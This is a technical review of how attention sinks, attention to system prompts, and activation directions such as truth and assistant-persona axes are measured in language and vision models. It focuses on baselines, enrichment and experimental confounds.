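In a text of 10,000 tokens, an even spread of attention would give 0.00098 to the first token, 0.00025 to the token at position 1,120 and 0.00010 to the token at position 9,530. By recalculation, a late token with the same raw score as the first would be about four to ten times as enriched. Secondary sinks are weaker in raw attention, but some may be just as strong relative to an even spread. A test on 64-token texts would miss these three.

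Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks may compensate for the weakening of the first token. The timing fits, because the secondary sinks appeared when the first token's share of attention had already fallen to its low point. New sinks must take attention from other tokens, but that competition alone doesn't explain this timing. A common cause in earlier layers would also fit, and the plot isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

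### Image tokens that pass one test and fail another

Zhang and colleagues looked for sinks in ten vision-language models and reported the layer in each where sinks took the largest share of the attention to the image. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Sinks per image | Attention relative to uniform share | Share of attention to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.9 | 1,259 | 66% |
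| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.7 | 163 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.5 | 342 | 24% |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 2,093 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2.6 | 488 | 81% |

The two measures of strength rank the models differently. Gemma-4-E2B's sinks hold a larger share than Pixtral's, but their enrichment is less than a quarter as high. The share is the total for all the sinks in an image, while enrichment also depends on how many tokens the model makes from the image.

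Zhang and colleagues classify a model as having sinks if they hold more than 15% of the attention to the image. Seven of the ten models meet this criterion. Recalculating from their figures gives eight models with a cut-off of 10% and six with a cut-off of 25%. The contrast between two InternVL models, which share the component that processes images but use different language models, is more robust. Sinks hold 2% of the attention to the image in one and 24% in the other, which supports the conclusion that the language model largely determines whether image sinks appear.

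The 100-fold rule also depends on the number of image tokens. A sink needs 10% of the attention to the image when there are 1,000 image tokens, and 1% when there are 10,000. With fewer than 100, no token can qualify, even if it receives all of that attention.

Leaving the text tokens out of the baseline also matters. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image gets 10% of all attention, and one image token gets a fifth of that, or 2% of the total. That token has 200 times its uniform share of the attention on the image, but only 22 times its uniform share of the attention on the whole prompt, so it would fail a 100-fold test if the baseline included the text. Both figures are correct, but only the first is relevant to someone who uses attention to find which part of the image the model relied on.

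Defining a sink as a token with a small value vector separates the Gemma-4 models from the others. Most of their layers use a sliding window, so the question's tokens can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, which excludes the sink at the start of the text. In those layers, image tokens receive the large shares of attention instead, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths and dominate the output. These image tokens are therefore sinks by the 100-fold rule but not by the small-value definition. In Gemma-4's full-attention layers, no image token receives a large share of attention.

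Zhang and colleagues tested several features by measuring how often a sink scored higher than another image token, where 50% is chance. The sink had the smaller value vector in 72% of comparisons on average, but in only 8% for the worst model. Cosine similarity between a token's key and the key of the text's own sink worked better. It scored the sink higher in at least 94% of comparisons in every model, and in at least 99% after they subtracted the mean image key from both keys.

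Fesser and colleagues found a similar split in vision transformers, which process images without a language model. When they ranked tokens by attention in three of these models, a special summary token came first in early layers and tokens for image patches came first in later ones. A ranking can't show that a sink exists, because some token comes first even when attention is nearly uniform. But they also found two groups among the sinks they detected in one of the models, DINOv2-G. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as the baseline. In deeper layers, the value vectors had normal lengths and the heads added nearly the same vector at every position. A definition based on attention alone would combine the two groups. One that requires a small value vector would suggest that sinks mostly disappear with depth, though this last point is an inference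 from the two groups.

High attention and a small value vector go together only when attention is nearly total. Fesser and colleagues prove that if a head's output is zero although every position gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, then

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,V_{\max},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. For a 90% sink, the limit is 11% of that length. For a 30% sink it is 233%, which rules out nothing. A head can then have no output because the value vectors of other tokens cancel the sink's.

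### Mamba models, which have no uniform share

Mamba models update a running summary of the text as they read each token, rather than computing attention weights. Researchers can rewrite this calculation as coefficients that show how much each earlier token contributes to each output, separately for thousands of channels. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) treated these coefficients as attention and channels as heads. They applied the 0.3 threshold to Falcon-Mamba-7B, using 170 texts of 16 tokens and 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. The first token scored higher than any other token, and its score rose with depth.

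The rise with depth may depend on the definition. Mamba's coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to one, so they have no uniform share. If they did sum to one, the average uniform share for 16 tokens would be 0.211, and the 0.3 threshold would be only 1.4 times that. A larger problem is that positive coefficients could cross a fixed threshold only because all the coefficients in a layer are larger. This is an inference from the formula, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether the coefficients grow with depth.

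Their attention maps also show increasing concentration on the first token, but this evidence is inconclusive because the maps show a softmax of the coefficients, which is also sensitive to scale. A softmax turns coefficients of 0.2 and 0.1 into shares of 52% and 48%, but it turns 4 and 2 into 88% and 12%, even though the first coefficient is twice the second in both cases.

Comparing tokens within a layer is safer, because multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number can't change which is largest. To compare layers, researchers could divide the absolute value of each coefficient by the sum of the absolute values for that output. The results would sum to one, so the uniform share could again serve as a baseline.

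## Experiments that create, weaken or remove attention sinks

Researchers can change a model and see what happens to its attention sinks. The baseline is either an untreated model, trained separately without the change, or an unedited forward pass, in which the same trained model processes the same text without edits.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) tested Softpick, a softmax replacement that doesn't force attention weights to sum to one. Swapping it into a finished Qwen model with a billion parameters reduced the attention on each head's eight most attended tokens by only 1.7%. In a smaller model trained with Softpick from the start, that attention was 24 times lower than in a matching softmax model. The finished Qwen model had already learned scores that favour the first token, so a late swap is a weak test of whether the softmax makes sinks form.

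The factor of 24 also needs a baseline, because Softpick heads can give out less attention in total than softmax heads. As a fraction of total attention, the eight tokens' share fell from 63% to 20%, a factor of 3.2. By recalculation, the Softpick heads gave out only about 13% as much attention as the softmax heads.

### Creating a sink in a finished model

The first token in a text can only attend to itself, has the first position code and is often a special start marker. Kiya and colleagues tested which of these properties matters by editing forward passes on 64-token texts and counting the heads that exceeded the 0.3 threshold.

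Moving the start marker to position 16 created a sink there in 76% of Llama 2 7B's heads, but 92% still had a sink at position 1. Changing the position code on the first token's key made little difference in most models. In texts without a start marker, forcing the token at position 16 to attend only to itself had a large effect in four of the five models.

| Model | Heads with a sink at position 16, unedited | After the edit |
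|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 15% |

The edit directly sets only position 16's own attention, which is one of the 49 positions in the average, so it can directly add at most 0.02. The rest of the increase comes from how later positions respond.

Kiya and colleagues suggest that the model reacts to an unmixed value vector. A token that attends only to itself passes on its own value vector instead of a blend. Repeating one token throughout a text has the same result without any edit, because all the value vectors are identical. With repeated tokens, Llama 3.2 3B produced extreme activations at every position, even though attention was spread out. This evidence was weaker in Mistral and Pythia.

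Because the weights and the text stay the same, random variation in training can't explain the difference between the edited and unedited passes. But the experiment doesn't show why the models learned to respond this way.

### Training without short contexts

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and varied which positions counted towards the training loss, the penalty for poor predictions. The loss for the control model counted positions 1 to 4,096.

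| Positions in the loss | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1–4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

Shortening the longest context hardly changed the sink ratio, but leaving out short contexts reduced it sharply. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks are a by-product of learning to predict from short contexts. On this account, a head that needs only nearby words puts its spare attention on the first token, which reduces the influence of distant words.

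However, the sink ratio was measured on 64-token texts in every model, so a model whose loss starts at position 1,024 was never trained to predict anything at the measured positions. The low ratio shows that early positions no longer favour the first token, but later positions might still favour it. Measuring attention from positions 2,048 to 4,096 in all the models would test this.

Attention sinks and extreme activations can occur separately, so the larger activations can't settle the question. When Sun and colleagues added a second rescaling step at the output of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio stayed at 44.7%.

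The untreated model is also one of many possible baselines. Its sink ratio ranged from 18.6% to 51.5% as the learning rate changed, and doubling the training data raised it to 63.3%. If two designs work best at different learning rates, comparing them at the same rate may mix the effect of the design with that of the rate.

### First-token attention during training, with and without gates

A gate gives a head another way to reduce its output. If $y_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, the gated output is

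$$\tilde y_i=g_i\odot y_i,$$

where $g_i$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's activation, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. A head with nothing useful to add can close its gate instead of sending its attention to a sink.

Qiu and colleagues found that gates reduced mean attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Sun and colleagues measured the percentage of heads above a threshold, which fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, so the similar figures are not a replication. They also found that the gate has to respond to the text, since gates with fixed values left that percentage at 41 to 44%.

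Kim and colleagues tracked attention to the first token while training two models of the Pythia-410M design, one gated and one ungated, on the same 15 billion tokens. They made the gated model's MLPs smaller to compensate for the gates' extra parameters. Attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers of the ungated model but stayed much lower throughout in the gated model. At the end of training, it averaged 0.084 across all layers in the ungated model and 0.013 in the gated model.

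The test texts had 512 tokens. At that length, an even spread of attention would give an average share of 0.013, which matches the gated model's average. The untreated model's average is about six times as high. Individual layers in the gated model could still be above or below an even spread.

The uniform share also affects how to interpret a test with longer texts. In an untreated model trained on 8,192-token texts, first-token attention fell from 0.015 to 0.008 when the test texts grew from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the sink pattern becomes less concentrated on the first token, but the uniform share also nearly halved, so the first token's enrichment stayed at about 7. Average attention to the strongest sinks, at any position, remained at 0.058. This suggests that other sinks strengthened relative to the uniform share but the first token did not.

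The evidence on vector size is less complete. Kim and colleagues divide the length of the first token's activation vector by the average length of the others, but they plot this ratio only for the final checkpoint. At that point, the ratio is high in the untreated model's middle and late layers and much lower in the gated model. They also tracked the largest single activation, averaged over layers, across 56 checkpoints. It grew from 8.7 to 320 in the untreated model and never exceeded 69.4 in the gated one. The largest activation can belong to any token, so this curve doesn't show exactly when the first token's vector grew.

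Gates seem to weaken sinks more than they move them. In models trained with end-of-text markers, Kim and colleagues placed such a marker halfway through a text. The marker became the strongest sink in 91% of tests without gates and 89% with them, but the average attention it received was 0.199 without gates and 0.055 with them.

### Equal attention shares, unequal influence

Attention shares are hard to compare between gated and ungated models because the gate acts after attention. Token $j$ contributes $a_{ij}v_j$ to an ungated head's output and $g_i\odot(a_{ij}v_j)$ to a gated head's. If both heads give a token half of their attention, its value vector is the same in both, and every gate value is 0.1, the token contributes a tenth as much to the gated head's output.

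The reverse can happen too. In this made-up example, the sink's value vector is close to zero.

| | Ungated head | Gated head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the sink | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Attention to all other tokens | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Gate value | none | 0.11 |
| Weight of the other tokens after the gate | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The gated head gives nine times as much attention to the text as the ungated head does. But if both heads divide their non-sink attention in the same proportions, their outputs are almost identical, because the sink scales down the ungated head's output and the gate scales down the gated head's.

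Several measures remain comparable, for different purposes:

- Enrichment and the ratio of two weights still show which tokens a head prefers, because the gate doesn't change the weights. They don't show how much the head contributes.
- Gate-weighted attention is a better measure of influence. Kim and colleagues multiply each position's attention to the first token by the root mean square of that position's gate values. This is an approximation, since a gate may close exactly those dimensions in which the first token's value vector is large.
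- The length of the vector that a token adds to the residual stream, after the gate and the head's output weights, takes those dimensions into account. Dividing it by the length of the whole residual stream vector allows for differences in scale between models.
- Perplexity on the same text compares the models' predictions, whatever happens inside. It was 29.5 for the untreated Pythia model and 28.0 for the gated one.

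Classifiers trained on activations can understate the information a model contains. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the next token from the activations of two Qwen models, one untreated and one gated. In layers 8 to 28, the classifiers for the untreated model did worse than assigning equal probability to every token, while those for the gated model did far better. Standardising each activation dimension removed most of the gap, and longer training at a lower learning rate largely closed the rest. The untreated model contained the information, but its extreme activations had made the classifiers hard to train.

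### Three untreated runs, three different baselines

Even with the right measure, an untreated model can be a poor baseline if it comes from a single training run. Rizwan and colleagues trained models with about a million parameters from three random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights. The untreated models gave the first token 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405 of their attention, and the gated models averaged 0.261. The gate therefore appears to reduce attention to the first token if the baseline is the first or third untreated run, but to increase it if the baseline is the second.

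| Untreated baseline | Attention to the first token | Apparent effect of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.455 | −43% |
| Second run | 0.089 | +193% |
| Third run | 0.405 | −36% |
| Mean of all three | 0.316 | −17% |

The two means differ by 0.055, with a recalculated standard error of about 0.15, so Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Their gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686 compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' work, so the experiment hardly tested what a closed gate does.

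Changing the training objective had a much clearer effect. When only the final answer counted towards the loss, the first token received 0.051, 0.046 and 0.050 of the attention in the three runs, all below the lowest untreated run. If the objective made no difference, all three would be lowest by chance one time in twenty. This is modest evidence on its own, but it fits Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks depend on which positions the model learns to predict.

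Seed variation also weakens a claim about the filler text. Rizwan and colleagues found a sink of 0.095 when 15% of the filler was random and 0.438 when half of it was. They used this comparison to choose their settings and say it isn't a result, but their discussion cites it as evidence that sinks grow when less of the text is worth reading. Each figure comes from one run, and the sink values for the three untreated seeds span almost the same range.

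The models were also poor at their task of finding the value paired with a given key. The untreated models answered 32% correctly, while picking one of the four values in the text at random would score 25%. Two designs that mostly used a simplified form of linear attention scored about 6%, below the 8.3% expected from blind guessing. Recall stayed at 33% when the answer-only objective removed most of the sink, but the models retrieved too little for this result to show whether sinks help retrieval.

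It isn't known whether larger models vary as much between seeds. Sun and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread over repeat runs, so a small difference, such as 46.0% versus 44.7%, may be noise. The fall to 1.2% is less likely to be noise. Kim and colleagues don't report a seed spread either, but they trained matched pairs across different model sizes, context lengths and text formats. The gated model gave the first token less attention in every pair, which partly makes up for the missing repeat runs.

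### Comparing prompts at the same layer

Within a trained model, depth can be a confounder. Sinks tend to form at a characteristic layer, so a classifier could predict an upcoming sink just by recognising the current layer. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) avoids this by comparing prompts within one model and at one layer, before any of them has a sink. In Qwen3 8B, for example, 10 prompts formed a sink at layer 3 and 40 at layer 7. Comparing the two groups at layer 2 shows whether their activations already differ.

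Yang and Song put the activations of all tokens at a layer into a matrix, subtract their average, and compute the singular values. These values measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If one value is much larger than the rest, the activations lie close to a line.

A classifier trained on attention measurements predicted whether a sink would form in the next layer with an average precision of 0.857. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks cases where a sink forms above cases where it doesn't. Adding summaries of the singular values raised average precision to 0.913, a gain of 0.056 (95% interval 0.028 to 0.087).

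This gain comes from pooling four models, and it isn't clear in any one of them. The estimates for individual models ranged from −0.094 in Qwen3 to +0.203 in GLM-4, which had only three positive cases. Pooling also means ranking prompts from different layers against each other, so differences between layers could still contribute to the gain. In a stricter test, Yang and Song ranked prompts only within a single model and layer. The gain was 0.107 for sinks that formed within two layers and 0.053 within three, and it disappeared within four. The interval for sinks that formed in the next layer just included zero.

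There is reasonable evidence of a change shortly before a sink forms, but the size of the change is uncertain. On 372 new Qwen3 prompts, the gain in predicting a sink exactly two layers ahead was 0.102, with an interval from −0.035 to 0.223.

Matching also limits where the comparison is possible. With 256-token texts, the sink first formed at layer 7 for 499 of 500 Qwen3 prompts, which left almost no variation to explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, sinks were already present at the first layer measured.

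### Random edits of the same size

To find out whether the singular values affect sinks, Yang and Song edited them. They waited until a layer had computed its attention, so that the edit could affect only later layers, and then changed the largest singular values $\sigma$:

$$\log\sigma'=\log\sigma+\eta d.$$

Here $d$ is a direction learned from differences between prompts, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. They then rescaled the values to keep the total variation constant.

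An unedited forward pass is not a sufficient baseline for this experiment, because almost any disturbance might change later attention. Yang and Song therefore also made edits in random directions and adjusted each one to the same relative size,

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert H'-H\rVert}{\lVert H\rVert},$$

where $H$ and $H'$ are the activation matrices before and after the edit. They measured the effect as later sink strength after a push along the direction minus later sink strength after an equal push against it.

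| Model, with $\rho$ = 0.025 | Effect of the learned direction | Middle 95% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 32B | −0.015 | −0.012 to 0.009 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.0563 | −0.0554 to 0.0555 |

In GPT-OSS, the effect was positive for all 30 prompts, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.063, which appears to be very strong evidence that it differs from zero. The evidence that it is larger than the effect of random edits is borderline (p = 0.046), because some random edits had almost as large an effect.

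The effect was also negative in Qwen2.5 7B, so of the three models, only GPT-OSS showed a positive effect. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, the learned direction points towards prompts that are close to forming a sink, but pushing activations in that direction weakened later sinks. A change that precedes sinks therefore doesn't necessarily promote them.

The sign in GPT-OSS isn't directly comparable. In half of its layers, late positions can't attend to the first token, so there is no single layer at which a sink forms and stays. Yang and Song instead used a direction that separates prompts with strong later sinks from prompts with weak ones. The opposite sign could come from this definition as well as from the model.

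Two edits matched in size at one layer may also not stay equally large at later layers. When Yang and Song made the Qwen2.5 edit one layer earlier, its effect at the original layer was slightly larger than the direct edit, but only about 24% of the intended change in the singular values remained. Researchers who use random edits as a baseline could therefore also report how large each edit is at the layer where they measure the sink.

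## Measurements over a conversation: attention to instructions and activation directions

In a chatbot, attention sinks usually form at the start of the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. Chatbots often follow these instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. To find out why, researchers track how much attention the instructions receive and how far activations move along directions linked to truthfulness or persona.

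### Drops between answers, plateaus within them

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and, in every round, asked a test question whose answer a short program could score. If the instruction was to always reply in French, for example, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Over eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less and began to follow its partner's.

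To look for a cause, the group measured the share of one head's attention that went to the system prompt in 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B. This share dropped sharply from one answer to the next but stayed roughly level within each answer.

Li and colleagues reject the simplest explanation, that the head spreads its attention evenly over a growing text. Suppose the system prompt and every message are 100 tokens long. With an even spread, the prompt's share of attention would fall from 50% to 33% during the model's first answer, from 33% to 25% during the user's next message, and from 25% to 20% during the second answer. An even spread would therefore produce a smooth decline no matter who was writing, but the measured share fell almost entirely between answers.

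This rules out an even spread of attention, but not dilution. If the user's words add high scores to the softmax and the model's own words add low ones, the prompt's share drops with each user message and barely changes during an answer, even if the prompt's own scores stay the same. The plateaus in the prompt's share are also increases relative to the uniform share. If the prompt's share stays at 30% while the text grows from 400 to 500 tokens, its enrichment rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

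The evidence also comes from a single head, in a different model from the one whose behaviour drifted. The sum starts at the first position, so an attention sink there would count as attention to the instructions. Li and colleagues say that the plot shows only that the two declines occur together.

### A falling share with rising enrichment

Suppose a 100-token system prompt receives 40% of a head's attention when the context is 500 tokens long, and 15% when it is 2,000 tokens long.

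| | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention share of the prompt | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Uniform share | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Enrichment | 2 | 3 |
| Average weight of a prompt token, divided by that of any other token | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The share has fallen by more than half, while enrichment has risen by half. If the head had kept its original preference of 2.7 to 1, dilution alone would have cut the share to 12%, a larger drop than the one observed. The stronger preference may have nothing to do with the instructions, because 1,500 tokens of low-scoring text would have the same effect.

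The head's output still depends on the raw attention share, so a researcher could correctly report both that the head favours the instructions more than before and that the instructions contribute less to its output.

A drop in a turn's raw share of attention can look like a finding even when it was almost certain to happen. According to *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026), attention to any single past turn inevitably falls as a dialogue gets longer, and critical information from early turns gets lost. The average share per turn has to fall, because it can be at most 20% with 5 turns and 5% with 20. One important turn could still keep its share, and a smaller share alone doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

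### How long a prompt leaves a trace

A more direct way to measure forgetting is to give a model two different prompts followed by the same text. Any later difference in activations must come from the prompts. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) did this with Pythia and Qwen models, using pairs of prompts that differed by anything from one word to the entire content. After $t$ tokens of shared text, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means faster forgetting. For comparison, a prompt's uniform share falls at the rate $\alpha=1$ once the text is much longer than the prompt.

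| | $\alpha$ | Left after the text grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform share, in long texts | 1 | 10% |
| Trained networks, beyond the first layers | 0.55–0.7 | 20–28% |
| Untrained networks of the same design | 0.2–0.5 | 32–63% |

The last column is recalculated from the exponents. The trained networks' attention to their prompts seems to hold up well compared with the uniform share, but it falls quickly compared with that of untrained networks.

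The comparison with untrained networks is the more reliable of the two, because Xiang measured both kinds over similar lengths of text. An exponent of 1 is too strict a baseline for short texts. By recalculation, the uniform share of a 25-token prompt falls with an exponent of only about 0.7 over the roughly 1,000 tokens that Xiang used for Pythia. The trained networks may therefore forget at nearly the rate that a uniform spread predicts. The exponents also depend on how the time axis is labelled. Xiang averaged activations over 16-token windows, and labelling each window by its centre instead of its end lowered the exponents by 0.05 to 0.10.

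Information from the prompt can also reach later tokens indirectly, when the model attends to tokens that have already absorbed some of it. Measuring attention to the prompt misses this route, and it also counts attention to a sink that carries nothing specific to the prompt. Xiang therefore calls attention weights a misleading proxy. They are still relevant, though, because early in training, raising the prompt's attention scores enough to cancel the dilution stopped the decay.

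### Lost attention and lost obedience

A model can become more obedient while its attention hardly changes. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow the system prompt even when the user asks for something conflicting. In Qwen3-1.7B, compliance in such conflicts, scored from 0 to 1 by another model, rose from 0.56 to 0.70, while attention to the system prompt just before the answer rose only from 0.822 to 0.827. Chen and colleagues present this shift in attention only as a clue to how the training works. The shift seems too small to explain the gain in compliance, although an average over many heads could hide large changes in a few.

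Experiments that raise attention directly have had mixed results. Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention $\pi$ with $\pi^k$ ($0 < k < 1$) and shrinks all other weights to match. For the same loss of general knowledge, it kept LLaMA2-chat-70B at least as close to its instructions in 16-turn conversations as two other methods did. But when Chen and colleagues tried it on conflicting requests, compliance stayed within 0.01 of its value without split-softmax in four models and fell by 0.06 in a fifth.

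Part of this disagreement may come from the formula. With $k=0.9$, a share of 0.15 rises by about 20%, to 0.18, but a share of 0.82 rises by only about 2%, to 0.84. Chen and colleagues tested inputs with one system prompt and one user request, so there was little lost attention to restore. In Xiang's tests, extra attention to the instruction tended to increase compliance in longer conversations. It also made models echo the instruction's wording, which a simple compliance score might miss.

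Models can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in the prompt. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models broke formatting instructions more often when the prompt also contained other tasks. A more prominent reminder nearly eliminated the problem, with average gains of 13% to 18%. The paper measured only whether the models followed the instructions, so the reminder may have worked by restoring attention or in some other way.

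Text that receives little attention isn't necessarily useless, either. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that search the web over many turns. Search results and web pages made up over 85% of the content by the end but received 25.6% of the attention, while the model's own reasoning received 53.7%. Enrichment was about 0.3 for the retrieved text and at least 3.6 for the reasoning, according to a rough recalculation that applies the final mix of text to every step. Attention to retrieved text also fell steeply with age, from about 10% for the latest turn to 1.7% for the one before and about 0.7% for older ones.

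Zhang and colleagues then hid all but the five most recent sets of results. One model's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.6%, which suggests that the old results were mostly a distraction. In the larger GPT-OSS-120B, hiding them broke about as many answers as it fixed, so this model sometimes needed text that receives little attention on average.

Plots of a single head, such as Li and colleagues', need particular caution because a head's attention share alone is weak evidence of its importance. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compared attention with the effect of blocking it in a small model that chooses between labelled options. Blocking attention to an option's name generally had a larger effect in layers with more of that attention (rank correlation 0.73). Among individual heads, the correlation was 0.01. That model doesn't generate text, so chatbots may differ.

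### A truth direction that reversed

Projections avoid some of these problems because they measure what the model has computed rather than which tokens it attended to. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They asked yes/no questions, supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn, and recorded the activation at each answer, so they could score both answers regardless of which one the model would have chosen.

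They trained a classifier on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The first version of this direction reversed when the model was told to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so they added examples with that instruction to the training data. They then replayed conversations and asked the test questions at different points, using an empty prompt as "turn 0".

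Their summary measure is a margin,

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q}\left[\phi(q,a^{+})-\phi(q,a^{-})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $a^{+}$ is the true answer to question $q$ and $a^{-}$ is the false one. If a conversation adds the same amount to both scores, the margin doesn't change. A made-up example with one question of each kind shows why this matters.

| | True answer | False answer | Margin |
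|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question, turn 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Generic question, later | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| Question on the conversation's topic, turn 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Question on the conversation's topic, later | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The average score falls by 2 for both questions. On the topic question, the true answer's score also drops below the false answer's. A researcher who tracked only the true answers would see both scores fall and might conclude that the model had become less certain of everything.

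Lampinen and colleagues found this kind of pattern. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, all answers shifted somewhat towards "false". The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about consciousness became negative. A conversation about the spiritual power of chakras also reversed the margin for questions on that topic. The model's own answers changed similarly, and the table shows the percentage that matched the researchers' answer key.

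| Questions | Empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | |
| Chakras | 77.8 | | 0 |

The generic questions are a strong control because they follow the same conversation at the same length. Length alone can't explain a reversal that affects only one topic. The control is not perfect, because the generic questions include some about the model's identity, and accuracy on those dropped to 63.3% after the chakra conversation.

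The reversal is harder to interpret. The classifier's direction stays fixed, so the model may have changed what it treats as true, or the direction may have stopped tracking truth in that context. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

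A turn 0 baseline also requires that the measurement works at turn 0. With an empty prompt, Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, close to guessing, so there was no reliable margin from which to measure a decline. Lampinen and colleagues left this model out of the longer conversations.

### Drift along the assistant axis

The assistant axis of Lu and colleagues measures persona instead of truth. It runs from the average of many role-played characters to the ordinary assistant. To track three models along this axis during conversations, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users who wanted help with code, help with writing, emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each topic. The models studied stayed near the assistant end when the topic was code. All three moved away from it in emotional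 and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. They were mostly stable in conversations about writing, but Gemma 2 27B drifted somewhat when users asked for particular creative voices.

Conversations of the same length thus ended at different places on the axis, so length alone doesn't explain the drift. The model may largely be following users' messages, which change as a conversation develops, rather than drifting through a slow internal process. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one.

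The averages could also mislead if conversations end at different times. Lu and colleagues averaged over the conversations that were still running at each turn, as long as there were at least ten. Suppose ten conversations stay at 8 and ten others stay at 4. If the ten at 8 end after turn 5, the average drops from 6 to 4 even though no conversation's value changed. Plotting only the conversations that reach the last turn would avoid this.

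To check the axis, Lu and colleagues replaced it with the first principal component of the characters' averages, the direction along which the characters differ most. This component doesn't use the ordinary assistant as an endpoint. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the axis was above 0.71 in every model.

The main result mostly held. Emotional and philosophical conversations again had the lowest projections, and code remained stable. But some of these conversations already had low projections at the first turn, which is an offset rather than drift. Some writing conversations started low and moved back towards the assistant. Both directions come from the same characters and questions, so a direction built from other data would be a stronger test.

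### The highest average and the steepest decline

A study of simulated users shows how a ranking can depend on the baseline. Developers often test chatbots with a second model that plays the user, but that model tends to slip back into acting like a helpful assistant. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 dialogues, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They took the difference between the average activations for the two viewpoints as a "user" direction.

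They then simulated users in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, with four kinds of instruction. A higher projection means the model is more user-like.

| Instructions for the simulated user | Average projection |
|---|---|
| Goal and demographic profile | −1.65 |
| Goal only | −1.69 |
| Goal and full profile | −1.78 |
| Goal and description of writing style | −1.80 |

The projection fell over the conversation in all four cases. Demographic profiles had the highest average but also a steeper decline. For example, suppose the projection falls in a straight line from −1.35 to −1.95 with a demographic profile, and from −1.54 to −1.84 with the goal alone. These averages match the table. The demographic profile looks better on average, but worse in the final message and even worse when measured as a change from the first message.

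Small differences in these averages don't deserve much weight, because Jeong and colleagues report no uncertainty for them. The top two differ by 0.04. A higher projection is also an imperfect sign of realism. Across other simulated conversations, the projection's correlation with similarity to real users was 0.43, or 0.31 after adjusting for answer length.

Jeong and colleagues also plot the average projection from the extraction data as a reference line. The extraction used the first token of a reflection about a finished dialogue, while the conversation trace averages over all the tokens of each message. This difference could explain part of the distance between the trace and the line, but it can't explain the decline, because the line is constant.

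### Four baselines for one conversation

Suppose a projection onto an assistant axis is 8 for an empty prompt and averages 4 in the data that researchers used to build the axis. In an emotional conversation it falls from 6 at turn 1 to 5 at turn 15, and in a neutral conversation about code it falls from 9 to 6.

| Baseline for the emotional conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 8 | Turn 15 | Apparent result |
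|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 0 (8) | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | low from the start, and falling |
| First turn (6) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | a slight decline |
| Extraction average (4) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | above average throughout |
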